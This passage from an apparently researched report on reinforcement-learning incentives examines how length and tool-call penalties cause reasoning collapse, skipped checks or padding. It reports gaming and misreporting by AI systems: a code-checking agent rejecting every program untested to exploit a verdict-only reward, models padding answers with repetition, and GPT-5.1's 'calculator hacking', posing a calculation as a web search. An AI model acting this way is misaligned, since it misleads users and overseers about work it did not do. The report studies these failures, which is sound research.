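Reasoning can also disappear when tokens are not penalised. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The model received 3 points for a right prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one, with up to 1 additional point for including the thinking marker and the answer label. After roughly 23,000 steps, its outputs became very long and its reward dropped sharply. Output then fell to nine tokens, enough for the required markers and the prediction, and stayed there while the reward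 recovered.

The reward had no length penalty. A cap of 3,600 tokens on each output may have contributed to the loss of coherent reasoning, but a more likely reason is that written reasoning didn't help on this task. A version of the same model trained only to give the answer, by imitating correct labels, was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 71.4% for a version that kept coherent reasoning. The researchers also wanted readable justifications, but the reward didn't depend on them. When they added a penalty for responses under 600 characters and adjusted another training setting, the model repeated three or four sentences before its answer. First training the model on worked examples of reasoning prevented the problem.

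### When answers get longer again

A penalty on every token doesn't always end in very short answers. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using the reward

reward = correctness − L/L_max

where L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the maximum allowed in training. The penalty applied to right and wrong answers alike. Reasoning became shorter at first while correctness held. Then average length began to rise, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer.

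He and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that continued pressure damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution, so that more of its answers became incoherent or ran on. It is unclear why this run ended differently from the one in which Lee and colleagues penalised every answer. Both rewards have the same form, but the models, training data and penalty weights all differed.

### How much reasoning can go safely?

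Despite these failures, one can reasonably argue that models write far more than they need and that a well-run training process can remove the excess. *DLER* best supports this view. Under its hard limit, wrong answers get no reward at any length, so training can't push the model towards short wrong answers as it does in the worked example.

Plain GRPO still lost accuracy under this limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, nearly half of the questions produced 16 answers that all scored zero, mostly because they exceeded it. Later, about 40% of questions produced 16 right answers, and these easy questions pulled the average length down to about 2,000 tokens. *DLER* discards both kinds of question and draws new ones until the batch is full. It also divides advantages by the spread across the whole batch instead of the spread within each question's 16 answers.

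The researchers also raised the cap on how far one update can increase a token's probability, because it had been blocking updates to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. With all these changes, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recovered its original accuracy on AIME 2024 despite writing much shorter answers. When the NVIDIA team used the same recipe with more elaborate length penalties, the balance between accuracy and length shifted without improving the overall trade-off.

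These results show that short reasoning and good accuracy are compatible on mathematics problems. They are weaker evidence about a penalty on every token, which, unlike a hard limit, rewards every further cut. The results also depended on the training data. With a small training set, *DLER* cut length by 55% but lost accuracy on some tasks. The team recovered the lost accuracy by merging selected changes back into the original model, and answers were still 47% shorter.

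He et al. looked more closely at which questions need long answers. They sampled 64 answers per question from untrained models and grouped the questions by how often the model got them right. On questions the model nearly always or almost never solved, longer answers were about as accurate as shorter ones. On questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and fell as answers got shorter or longer than that. This is a correlation, because the experiment didn't control answer length. But when they trained Qwen3-1.7B with the short-answer reward, accuracy also improved on a notable share of the questions it had solved between 25% and 50% of the time.

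For each question, their own method compares the accuracy of the shorter half of the sampled answers with that of the longer half. It penalises length if the shorter half did better, rewards length if the longer half did better, and ignores length if they tied. The halves tie when none of the answers are right, so the problem in the worked example doesn't occur.

On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut its output from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Ordinary GRPO with no length term reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens, so about four-fifths of the saving required no length reward. Output was capped at 6,144 tokens during training, which probably explains part of that saving, as with the capped training that Liu and colleagues used for comparison.

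A separate experiment on the shopping model provides evidence from outside mathematics. RecGPT-Mobile tested a query generator with the shopper's history alone, with a short rationale listing the relevant evidence, and with a full five-stage rationale. Word overlap with the query in the data was 0.228 with the history alone, 0.315 with the short rationale and 0.310 with the full one, so the stages after the evidence added nothing. The full rationale raised the score by only 0.023 when the shopper's intent was obvious, but by 0.087 when the history pointed to several possible intents. Cutting reasoning uniformly would save tokens in both cases but would lower the score mostly in the second.

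### Telling compression from collapse

Shorter reasoning counts as compression if the task didn't need the removed tokens, and as collapse if it did. Average length and accuracy on one benchmark often don't show which has happened. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the correct-only run that survived lost 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500 while using 59% fewer tokens, which an operator might accept. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2%. Problems that the original model solved only some of the time are the most useful test, because a guess or a memorised method may be enough to solve easy ones.

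Length should also still vary with difficulty. ACOER used an average of 603 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 3,986 on the hardest. In the runs that collapsed, right and wrong answers converged on similar short lengths. In the run where length rose again, a reader who saw only the average might have thought the model was recovering its reasoning. Only separate figures for right and wrong answers showed where the extra tokens came from.

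A single quality score can hide a decline in another aspect of quality. Over the training run in which the shopping model stopped reasoning, its score for expression rose from 0.706 to 0.806, while its score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour fell from 0.628 to 0.388. The queries read well but had less to do with the shopper, so a check only for plausible-looking output would have scored the model higher after its reasoning collapsed.

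Before collapsing, several of these runs produced a model that gave shorter answers and was nearly as accurate, so a developer could have kept that model by stopping early. Lee and colleagues report one possible warning sign. In runs that collapsed, the share of groups whose answers all had the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. In stable runs it stayed below 35%. That threshold comes from one small model and needs testing elsewhere.

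To attribute a collapse to the length penalty, a developer also needs a run with the same data and length cap but no penalty. Without that comparison, the nine-token outputs that Mule and colleagues found would look like an effect of a length penalty.

### Does the reasoning move elsewhere?

If a penalty counts only tokens in the thinking section, a model could in principle move its reasoning to the visible answer or to code comments. The evidence that penalised models do this is weak. None of these experiments set out to test it, and none involved writing code.

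Ling and colleagues give one suggestive example. Asked how much more two friends must earn to reach 200 dollars, the original model worked through the sums in its thinking section and again in its answer, using 265 tokens. The trained model had no thinking section, but its 54-token answer still added 83 and 91 and subtracted the total from 200. In this example, training removed duplicate working rather than moving it into the answer. Moving it would not have reduced the penalty, which covered the whole response.

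There is some evidence that models don't simply move all their reasoning into the visible answer. Lee and colleagues penalised only thinking tokens, yet the combined length of the thinking and the answer fell by 90% in the run that applied the penalty to every response. The shopping model also had a reason to move its rationale, because its penalty ignored tokens in the final query. But the team treated any explanation after the query as a serious failure, which removed that incentive. Serious failures did rise, but the category covers several other faults, so the rise doesn't show that the model tried to move its rationale.

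A direct test of whether a penalty makes a model move its reasoning elsewhere would be to train one copy with a penalty on thinking tokens only and another with no penalty, then compare the reasoning in their visible answers and code comments. Penalising every token the model writes would remove the incentive to move reasoning, but the model would still have an incentive to skip it.

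## When do agents save effort by choosing low-value actions?

An agent that works over several steps can cut actions as well as written reasoning. It can run fewer tests, skip a search or submit its answer early, and each of these saves effort whether or not the task needed the missing step. An agent that skips a needed step may be exploiting a measure on which it can score well without that step, in which case the measure needs improving. It may instead have misjudged how much work the task needs, in which case the agent itself needs improving.

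One clear case of exploitation predates language-model agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. One is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by producing variants and favouring those that pass the most tests. To prevent runaway computation, researchers limited how much processor time a variant could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. These used no processor time, so they never reached the limit, but they did nothing useful. Misjudgement can't explain this, because GenProg doesn't estimate what a task needs. The anecdote doesn't include how often this happened.

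The two explanations are harder to tell apart for language-model agents, and there is less evidence than for length penalties on mathematics problems. The most detailed case comes from a single training project.

### A code judge that tests less

Deng, Li and colleagues (*Beyond the Verdict*, 2026) trained an agent called Arbiter to check programs written for programming contests. Arbiter receives the problem statement and one candidate program. It can write and run its own tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment), with up to 30 tool calls and 30 minutes per attempt. It then submits a verdict, a short diagnosis and, if it suspects a fault, a script that prints an input meant to make the program fail. A separate judging system checks whether the input is valid and whether the program fails on it.

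Hack success is the share of faulty programs that Arbiter breaks this way. In programming contests, hacking a program means finding an input that makes it fail, so high hack success is good and is unrelated to reward hacking.

In one diagnostic run, the reward depended only on whether the agent's verdict on each program was right. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, an agent could earn 85% of the maximum reward by rejecting every program without running a test. Average tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to above 70%. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

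This is exploitation, but not of a cost signal. The reward didn't penalize running tests, although an attempt that ran past the token limit scored zero. An agent can learn to skip a check even when there is no penalty for running it, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the check.

Deng and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that most of the credit for rejecting a program depends on evidence. Correctly rejecting a program now earns 0.05. A script that runs adds 0.05, a legal input adds 0.10, an input that breaks the program adds 0.75, and naming the right type of failure adds the last 0.05. Correctly accepting a program still earns the full 1.00, because no test input can prove that a program is correct.

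Arbiter can therefore save effort by accepting a program without looking for faults. On the training set, always accepting would earn 0.15 on average and always rejecting without a script would earn about 0.04, both far below the roughly 0.78 that a trained agent averaged. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 for accepting a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left this penalty out of the final version.

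### Too much of a useful penalty

The new reward created a different problem. Over 50 training steps, the median response grew from 22,600 tokens to 29,500, and the share of aborted attempts rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Nearly all of the aborted attempts ran out of time. Training discards timed-out attempts instead of scoring them, so the agent had little incentive to finish faster.

Deng and colleagues responded with a length penalty that subtracts 0.6 from an attempt's reward if all of the following hold:

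- The attempt earned at least 0.9.
- It is longer than the upper quartile of the top-scoring attempts on the same program, meaning that it would fall among their longest quarter.
- At least a quarter of the 16 attempts on that program share the top score.

The penalty therefore doesn't apply to failures or rare successes. It lowers the reward for a long successful attempt from 1.0 to 0.4, which is still more than an attempt earns for failing to break a faulty program. The training also doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so it avoids GRPO's usual rescaling problem.

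Even this careful penalty shortened responses too much when it stayed on throughout training. In a comparison run, the median response first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, where hack success peaked at 62.3%. As the median fell further to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns dropped from 10 to 7 and hack success slipped to 59.1%. The penalty greatly reduced wasted attempts, bringing the abort rate down to 1.1%. But by then there were few timeouts left to prevent, so further shortening weakened checking for little benefit.

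The way the threshold is set helps explain why the pressure to shorten attempts didn't stop. The penalty compares each attempt with other successful ones, so the longest still lose reward however short they all become. The rule doesn't account for the length at which further cuts begin to do harm.

With three fewer turns, Arbiter probably ran fewer useful tests, although the figures don't show which ones it dropped. The evidence for exploitation is weaker here than in the diagnostic run, where the agent got credit for checking it hadn't done and its reward rose. Arbiter's average reward fell from 0.777 to 0.755 along with hack success, so it wasn't earning more by hiding weaker work. A better explanation is that the penalty was too strong for too long. Hack success fell by only 3.2 percentage points in a single run, and some of that could be chance.

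Hack success can also stay almost flat while behaviour changes. In the run without a penalty, it rose only from 59.8% to 60.9% between steps 79 and 179. Meanwhile, the share of faulty programs that Arbiter wrongly accepted, and so never tried to break, fell from 17.7% to 11.3%. But the share it lost to aborted attempts rose from 4.5% to 17.7%, and overall verdict accuracy fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. The same breakdown for the penalised run would help show whether Arbiter had started to accept programs too readily or had become worse at finding faults.

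Deng and colleagues trained the final agent by alternating between phases with and without the penalty. When the reward stopped rising, they switched the penalty on by hand for 20 steps at a time, starting at steps 90, 160 and 230. In the phases without it, the agent could again take as long as a difficult program required. Compared with an unpenalised run from the same checkpoint, the alternating run had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and it avoided a late drop in reward.

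Across four test sets, the fully trained Arbiter wrote 22% to 33% fewer tokens per program than the same model before training, but took 1.2 to 2.1 more turns on average, so it didn't save tokens by interacting less with its tools. Its overall hack success rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. These results reflect the whole training process, so they don't isolate the effect of alternating the penalty.

### What a price on tool calls teaches

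A developer can also charge for tool calls directly. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, propose a method called OTC that reduces the credit for a correct answer as the number of tool calls rises. One version multiplies the credit by

cos(πm / (2m + c))

where m is the number of calls and c is a constant that sets how tolerant the reward is. With c at 2, a correct answer earns 1.00 with no calls, 0.71 with one, 0.50 with two and 0.38 with three.

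Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after one search. Searching earns 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 on average, less than the 0.60 from answering from memory. With c at 10, the search keeps 97% of its credit and earns 0.77, so searching is better. As with guessing under a token price, whether skipping the search is a shortcut depends on how much a wrong answer harms the operator. The reward also doesn't account for the fact that an answer from memory has no source the operator can check.

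A second version, for GRPO, estimates how many calls a question needs from the fewest used in any correct attempt. A lucky guess can make this estimate too low. If four attempts skip the search and each has a one-in-four chance of guessing right, there is a 68% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, the estimate drops to zero calls, and attempts that found the answer by searching look wasteful. The method can also carry the lowest count into later rounds of training, so one lucky guess may have a lasting effect. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that this reference point shifts with the agent's own behaviour.

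Wang, Qian and colleagues report that small and medium-sized Qwen models that could search or run code made up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy. They also report a large rise in tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by total tool calls. Tool productivity is misleading unless accuracy is reported with it. An agent that answers 80 questions correctly with 100 calls has a productivity of 0.8, while one that answers 60 correctly with 20 calls scores 3.0 with a quarter fewer correct answers.

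Researchers disagree about whether OTC preserves accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC consistently reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, by 14.2% in one case. But OTC's code isn't public, and the comparison allowed only one tool call per question, so these results can't establish whether agents trained with OTC skip calls they need.

Some agents become more accurate while using tools less. On one mathematics benchmark, *AdaTIR* reports 44.4% fewer tool calls and accuracy 6.6 percentage points higher than its baseline. Yan (2026), in *Act Wisely*, describes an image-reasoning agent that made orders of magnitude fewer tool calls and also became more accurate. Its training separates the two goals, so the agent learns to solve the task before it learns to rely less on tools.

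That order matters because an untrained agent often uses tools badly. Its early searches may lower its reward without improving the answer, so training discourages them. Once the agent rarely searches, it has few examples from which to learn that a good search helps. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can cause this avoidance. Such an agent is closer to misjudging the tool's value than to exploiting the reward, although the penalty caused the misjudgement.

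A drop in calls is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), the number of visual tool calls an agent made per question fell from about 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 over roughly the first 300 training steps. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent had learned to use tools selectively. But Arbiter's calls also fell steeply under the verdict-only reward, when it was learning to guess. One way to distinguish selective use from guessing is to force the trained agent to use the tool on questions where it chose not to, and see whether its answers improve.

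Developers can also avoid charging for calls that the task is likely to need. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) subtracts

α × max(0, n − B) / B

where n is the number of calls, B is an allowance based on the calls in a reference solution, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An agent with an allowance of four calls gains nothing under this term by making three, and a separate part of the reward falls if it leaves out a required call. This works for training tasks with a known solution, but nobody has a reference solution for most open-ended work. Another proposal, which *CARE-PO* mentions, rewards individual calls to stop agents from cutting them indiscriminately, though an agent might then make empty calls to earn the credit.

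### When stopping is the right choice

Judging whether an agent stopped too early requires a standard for when it should have stopped. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for choosing between stopping now and buying one more tool. As with reasoning tokens, the tool is worth buying if its expected gain divided by its cost is at least λ.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can make a different mistake. Suppose the battery researcher must first find a supplier's former name and then search a recall register under that name. Each search deducts 0.1 points, and the finished answer earns 1. The first search alone produces no answer and loses 0.1, so the agent stops, even though completing both searches would gain 0.8. An observer might mistake this failure to plan for an attempt to protect the budget by avoiding work.

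Feng and colleagues train a separate program to decide which tools to make available before the agent starts. The program works down a ranked list of tools, comparing stopping now with the best result from continuing. In a simulated retail customer-service setting, it cut the average number of available tools from 7 to 4.4. The agent still completed a similar share of tasks, so the reduction was a saving rather than a shortcut.

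### Can agents tell when to give up?

An agent can only stop sensibly if it has some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can estimate this. The researchers first let a model complete a task without enforcing a budget and recorded every step and its cost. They then showed the same model the record up to each turn, along with how much it had spent, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range for the remaining cost or say that it couldn't finish within a stated budget. The researchers compared each answer with the recorded run.

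In tests on box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. Task performance correlated only weakly with the accuracy of budget predictions, at about 0.35.

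These errors are misjudgements, since the models had nothing to gain from a wrong prediction. They also suggest that, at least on these tasks, agents are more likely to continue a hopeless task than to give up on a feasible one.

The predictions were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model said it couldn't finish would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero for the search questions, where runs were short. The calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask for a prediction at every turn.

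When researchers asked during successful runs whether the agent could finish, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, which saved the most tokens, wrongly predicted failure 6.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, which saved the least, did so 2.2% of the time. These rates are per prediction, and one false alarm is enough to end a run. If a successful run had five predictions and the errors were independent, a 6.6% error rate would end 29% of these runs. The actual losses were smaller, probably because false alarms were concentrated in certain runs. For an agent that normally succeeds half the time, a drop of 4.2 percentage points in the success rate means abandoning about one in twelve runs that would have succeeded.

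Training a model to make these predictions can lead it to exploit the reward rather than just misjudge the task. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the box-pushing puzzles with a reward of 0.2 for correctly saying that a task was impossible within the budget. When the task was possible, a range that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8, with more for a narrower range. They made this reward larger to discourage the model from calling every task impossible. But with reinforcement learning alone, the model either did that or gave answers in an invalid format.

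If half the tasks were possible, the untrained model would have earned more by always answering "impossible" than by always giving a range. Always answering "impossible" earns 0.10 on average. Before training, the model's ranges contained the true cost only 10.5% of the time, so always giving a range would have earned at most 0.5 × 0.105 × 1.8, or about 0.095, even if every successful range had been perfectly narrow. An agent would abandon every task if it decided when to stop using a model that always answered "impossible".

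First training the model on correct examples prevented this collapse. That step alone raised its accuracy at judging whether a task was possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the cost remained harder, and after both training stages the model's ranges still missed the true cost more than half the time.

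## When do agents pad their output or tool use?

Some measures reward long answers, visible effort or frequent tool use. A model can raise its score by adding more of these, even if the additions don't help it do the task.

Training experiments on models that write text provide the most detailed evidence of padding. The evidence on padded tool use is weaker and comes mainly from OpenAI's measurements of its own chatbots.

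### Repetition on hard questions

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They first gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing for length. The model's reasoning still grew to the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped to near zero.

To stabilise the length, they introduced a "cosine reward" with three rules. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, a short right answer earns more than a long one, and a long wrong answer loses less than a short one. The third rule is meant to make the model think for longer about questions it can't yet solve. For each kind of answer, the reward follows half a cosine wave between two set values:

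reward = r_max + (r₀ − r_max) × (1 + cos(πL/L_max)) / 2

L is the answer's length, L_max is the limit, r₀ is the reward at zero length, and r_max is the value the reward approaches near the limit. An answer that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty.

Suppose the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.5 as length increases, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to 0. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the rewards at two lengths are:

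| Answer | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.93 | 0.57 | −0.35 |
| Wrong | −0.85 | −0.15 | +0.71 |

Suppose the model adds 8,000 tokens of repetition that don't affect whether its answer is right. The repetition raises its average reward by about 0.5 on a question it solves 20% of the time, and lowers it by about 0.25 on a question it solves 90% of the time. With these values, padding raises the average reward whenever the model solves the question less than two-thirds of the time.

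Yeo and colleagues observed this pattern. The cosine reward stabilised training at first and improved results on other benchmarks. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. The pressure to write more was strongest when training accuracy was low, consistent with the example.

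To fix this, they penalized repeated N-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens. The penalty worked best when applied directly to the repeated tokens. They also gave it a low discount factor, which limits how far the penalty carries back to earlier tokens, so the feedback showed the model where it had repeated itself. The model trained with the penalty wrote shorter reasoning and scored higher on the benchmarks than the one trained without it.

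That comparison shows that the repetition was wasteful, but not that the cosine reward caused it, because both runs used that reward. The evidence for a causal link is the pattern across questions and the form of the incentive. The remedy is also limited, because a penalty on exact repetition would miss a model that restated the same point in new words.

Later work suggests making any reward for length more selective. He and colleagues, for example, reward length only on questions where longer answers turn out to be more accurate. This removes the general bonus for long failures, although a model could still add useless tokens on questions where longer reasoning helps. A bonus for long wrong answers doesn't always produce padding. The run by Lee and colleagues may have included such a bonus, and it still ended with very short outputs.

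### Counting signs of reasoning

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude that explicitly rewarding long responses may lead to reward hacking without making the model reason better. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its responses grew longer as its accuracy rose. They conclude that the extra length was a consequence of the improvement rather than its cause.

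They also explored an "action reward" to encourage complex reasoning actions, such as verifying a result or reflecting on an approach. This reward is more specific than one for length, but it can have a similar weakness. If the developer identifies these actions by their wording, a model can earn the reward by writing "let me check" without checking anything.

Yeo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" can be poor indicators of reasoning quality. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without first teaching it from examples of long reasoning, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but these words did not become significantly more common. In another experiment, they changed how training spread the credit for a correct answer across earlier tokens. The Llama model then used "alternatively" more often because it quickly abandoned any approach that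 didn't seem to lead straight to an answer, and its performance fell. "Alternatively" became rarer when the model was padding and more common when it was giving up too soon, so neither a rise nor a fall in its use reliably indicates better reasoning.

Even growth in length can have an unrelated cause. In the Qwen experiment, responses shortened early in training and then lengthened again, but never beyond their original length. As they lengthened, the model's behaviour also moved back towards the original model's. Yeo and colleagues suspect that both changes came from a standard training term that discourages large departures from the original model. An observer who saw only the lengthening could mistake it for the model learning to think for longer.

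### When extra guesses are free

A measure can encourage padding without explicitly rewarding length if it gives credit for every correct item and doesn't penalize incorrect ones. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions people express in short videos. The model could use any words, so the scoring method grouped related ones using emotion wheels, which are diagrams of how emotions relate to each other.

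The model began to produce long lists of emotions. Synonyms didn't lower its score, and each extra word gave it another chance to match a human label. The lists were slower to produce and harder to read.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for naming more emotions than the human annotators did. Each penalty multiplies the accuracy reward by a number below 1. The table shows the multiplier for a model that lists six emotions when the annotators gave three, and the test score after training with each penalty.

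| Penalty | Multiplier for six words instead of three | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| Loosest | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| Strictest | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, but the strictest also degraded the reward. The small drops in the test score may exaggerate the loss in quality, because the score ignores synonyms and gives credit for lucky matches, which favours the model with no penalty.

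The penalty labelled "loosest" can be the strictest of the three. It multiplies the reward by the logarithm of the number of human labels divided by the logarithm of the number of words in the model's answer. When the annotators gave only one label, the numerator is log 1, or zero, so a two-word answer earns nothing. The other two penalties would halve its reward.

Rubrics for long answers can have a similar weakness. HealthBench tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations and grades each response against a list of criteria. A longer response may contain more useful advice, but it also has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore began adjusting the scores for length in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length raises the score, then subtracted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

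The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from the highest score among the five models that OpenAI compares, 64.2, to the lowest, 50.9. GPT-5.1 also writes the longest responses, averaging 4,222 characters. GPT-5.5 averages 2,313 characters, and its score falls only from 58.4 to 56.5. These figures show that the test favoured long responses, but they don't show that GPT-5.1 learned to exploit this. Some of the additional text may have helped patients.

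How much length inflates scores depends heavily on the grading criteria. To correct for length, OpenAI subtracts 3.92 points per 500 characters on the harder version of HealthBench but only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, so no single correction would fit both.

The adjusted score would also be risky as a training reward. Responses under 2,000 characters get a bonus at the same rate, so an empty response would gain about 12 points for its length alone. Training on this score could reward leaving things out instead of padding.

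### What a bonus for tool use rewards

Developers sometimes want an agent to use a tool more often, for instance because it answers from memory when it should search. The simplest approach is to give the agent a bonus for each call. The agent can then earn the bonus with useless calls, such as searches whose results it ignores.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a search adds a bonus of 0.1. The agent is right 60% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after a proper search, but reading the search results incurs 0.25 in token charges. An empty search incurs almost none. The table compares three ways of awarding the bonus, and assumes that every right answer after a proper search has a page to support it.

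| Behaviour | Bonus for any search | Bonus only if the answer is right | Bonus only if the answer is right and a retrieved page supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empty search | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Proper search | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

A bonus for any search makes an empty search the best choice. Restricting the bonus to right answers doesn't change this, because the agent can often answer correctly from memory and add an empty search. A proper search becomes the better choice only when the bonus depends on what the search contributed. But the developer still needs a reliable way to check that the cited page supports the answer, or the agent could earn the bonus by citing a page that only looks relevant.

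The reward for the code-checking agent Arbiter follows a similar principle. Most of the credit for rejecting a program depends on finding a real fault, though an agent could still earn a little with a pointless test script.

### Calculator hacking

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes superficial tool use outside the laboratory by GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model in ChatGPT. In this behaviour, called calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. For example, a user who asks about mortgage costs could get an answer that appears to draw on current information from the web when the tool has only multiplied two numbers.

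The OpenAI researchers classify this as a new form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series releases they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026.

The reported cause is a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If so, calculator hacking is a case of padding, because the model learned to make calls that earned credit without finding anything. However, Williams and colleagues don't discuss the cause or compare GPT-5.1 with a version trained on a corrected reward, so the cause is much less well established than the behaviour itself.

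OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model may also benefit because a calculation, unlike a real search, returns no pages that it might have to cite. The two explanations are compatible, because a calculation could both earn credit for using the tool and avoid the work of citing sources.

Calculator hacking continued after GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to label samples of real ChatGPT conversations. They found 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, or about one response in 2,800. Given the sample sizes, these rates correspond to roughly 20 and 250 flagged responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

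The comparison is also limited because the samples excluded business accounts, programming traffic and conversations with attached files, and the grader could make mistakes. The rates cover all responses, including those that never used the browser, so the share of browser-using responses with this fault must be higher than the published figures. If GPT-5.4 used the browser more often than GPT-5.2, that could explain part of the increase.

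OpenAI didn't foresee that calculator hacking would occur about three times as often in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. Its simulated deployment of GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, about one-twentieth of the observed rate. This was the largest error among the 20 kinds of behaviour it tracked, and Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. When OpenAI released the model, it judged that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, though that judgment covered many behaviours and gave most weight to the most concerning ones.

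Calculator hacking doesn't seem to depend on a particular style of recent request. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested GPT-5.1 on conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The behaviour appeared about as often as it did in the model's actual deployment. Since those conversations predate GPT-5.1 by more than a year, the result suggests that the model had a general tendency that ordinary requests could trigger.

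Calculator hacking is rare compared with other ways these models mislead users. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the overall rate of deception for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6% of real traffic, more than a hundred times its rate of calculator hacking. The two figures come from different samples, so the ratio is approximate. The overall rate includes false claims about what tools returned, invented facts and overconfident answers. Calculator hacking can be harder for a user to notice than some of these faults, because the model did call a tool and the arithmetic may be correct.

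### Rankings of token use

People can also pad a count of AI use. In 2026, employees at Amazon and Meta reportedly ran agents on needless tasks to climb internal rankings of token use. The employees were gaming the measure, since the rankings gave them a reason to use more tokens, while the agents only carried out the tasks they received. Transcripts and token ledgers might not reveal this waste, because the agent could have done the work competently and the ledger could have recorded every token correctly. To find it, the company would have to ask whether anyone needed the task done.

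## Do agents hoard budget or move costs to others?

Padding raises a count by using more than the task needs. An agent can also improve its figures by hoarding budget that the task or other agents need, or by indirect transfer, which means moving a cost outside what its own figures measure.

There is little evidence that agents hoard budget or move costs to others. The one experiment that comes close to studying hoarding didn't measure it. The best-documented cases of moving costs are design choices that developers made openly, and the clearest harmful case comes from a simulated vending-machine business.

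### Saving, stopping early and hoarding

Suppose the battery research agent submits its report with $8 of its $10 left and four of the twelve suppliers unchecked. We can't tell why from the balance alone. The agent may have wrongly believed it had finished, saved money for expensive checks and then run out of time, or kept the money because a high final balance improves its score.

Upcoming costs can justify a reserve. Suppose an agent has 8 dollars left and four suppliers to check. Each supplier takes 50 cents of searches, and one of them might also require a 3-dollar company record, so the agent has a reason to hold 5 dollars. The other 3 dollars are surplus. Once the agent learns that it won't need the record, the justified reserve falls to 2 dollars.

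Two changes to the task would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Leftover money stops counting towards the score | The agent learns that four checks remain and what they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent saving | It keeps the same reserve | It keeps only what the checks may cost, and spends it on them |
| Stopping early by mistake | It stops at the same point | It carries on |
| Hoarding for the score | It spends more and checks the suppliers | It still stops |

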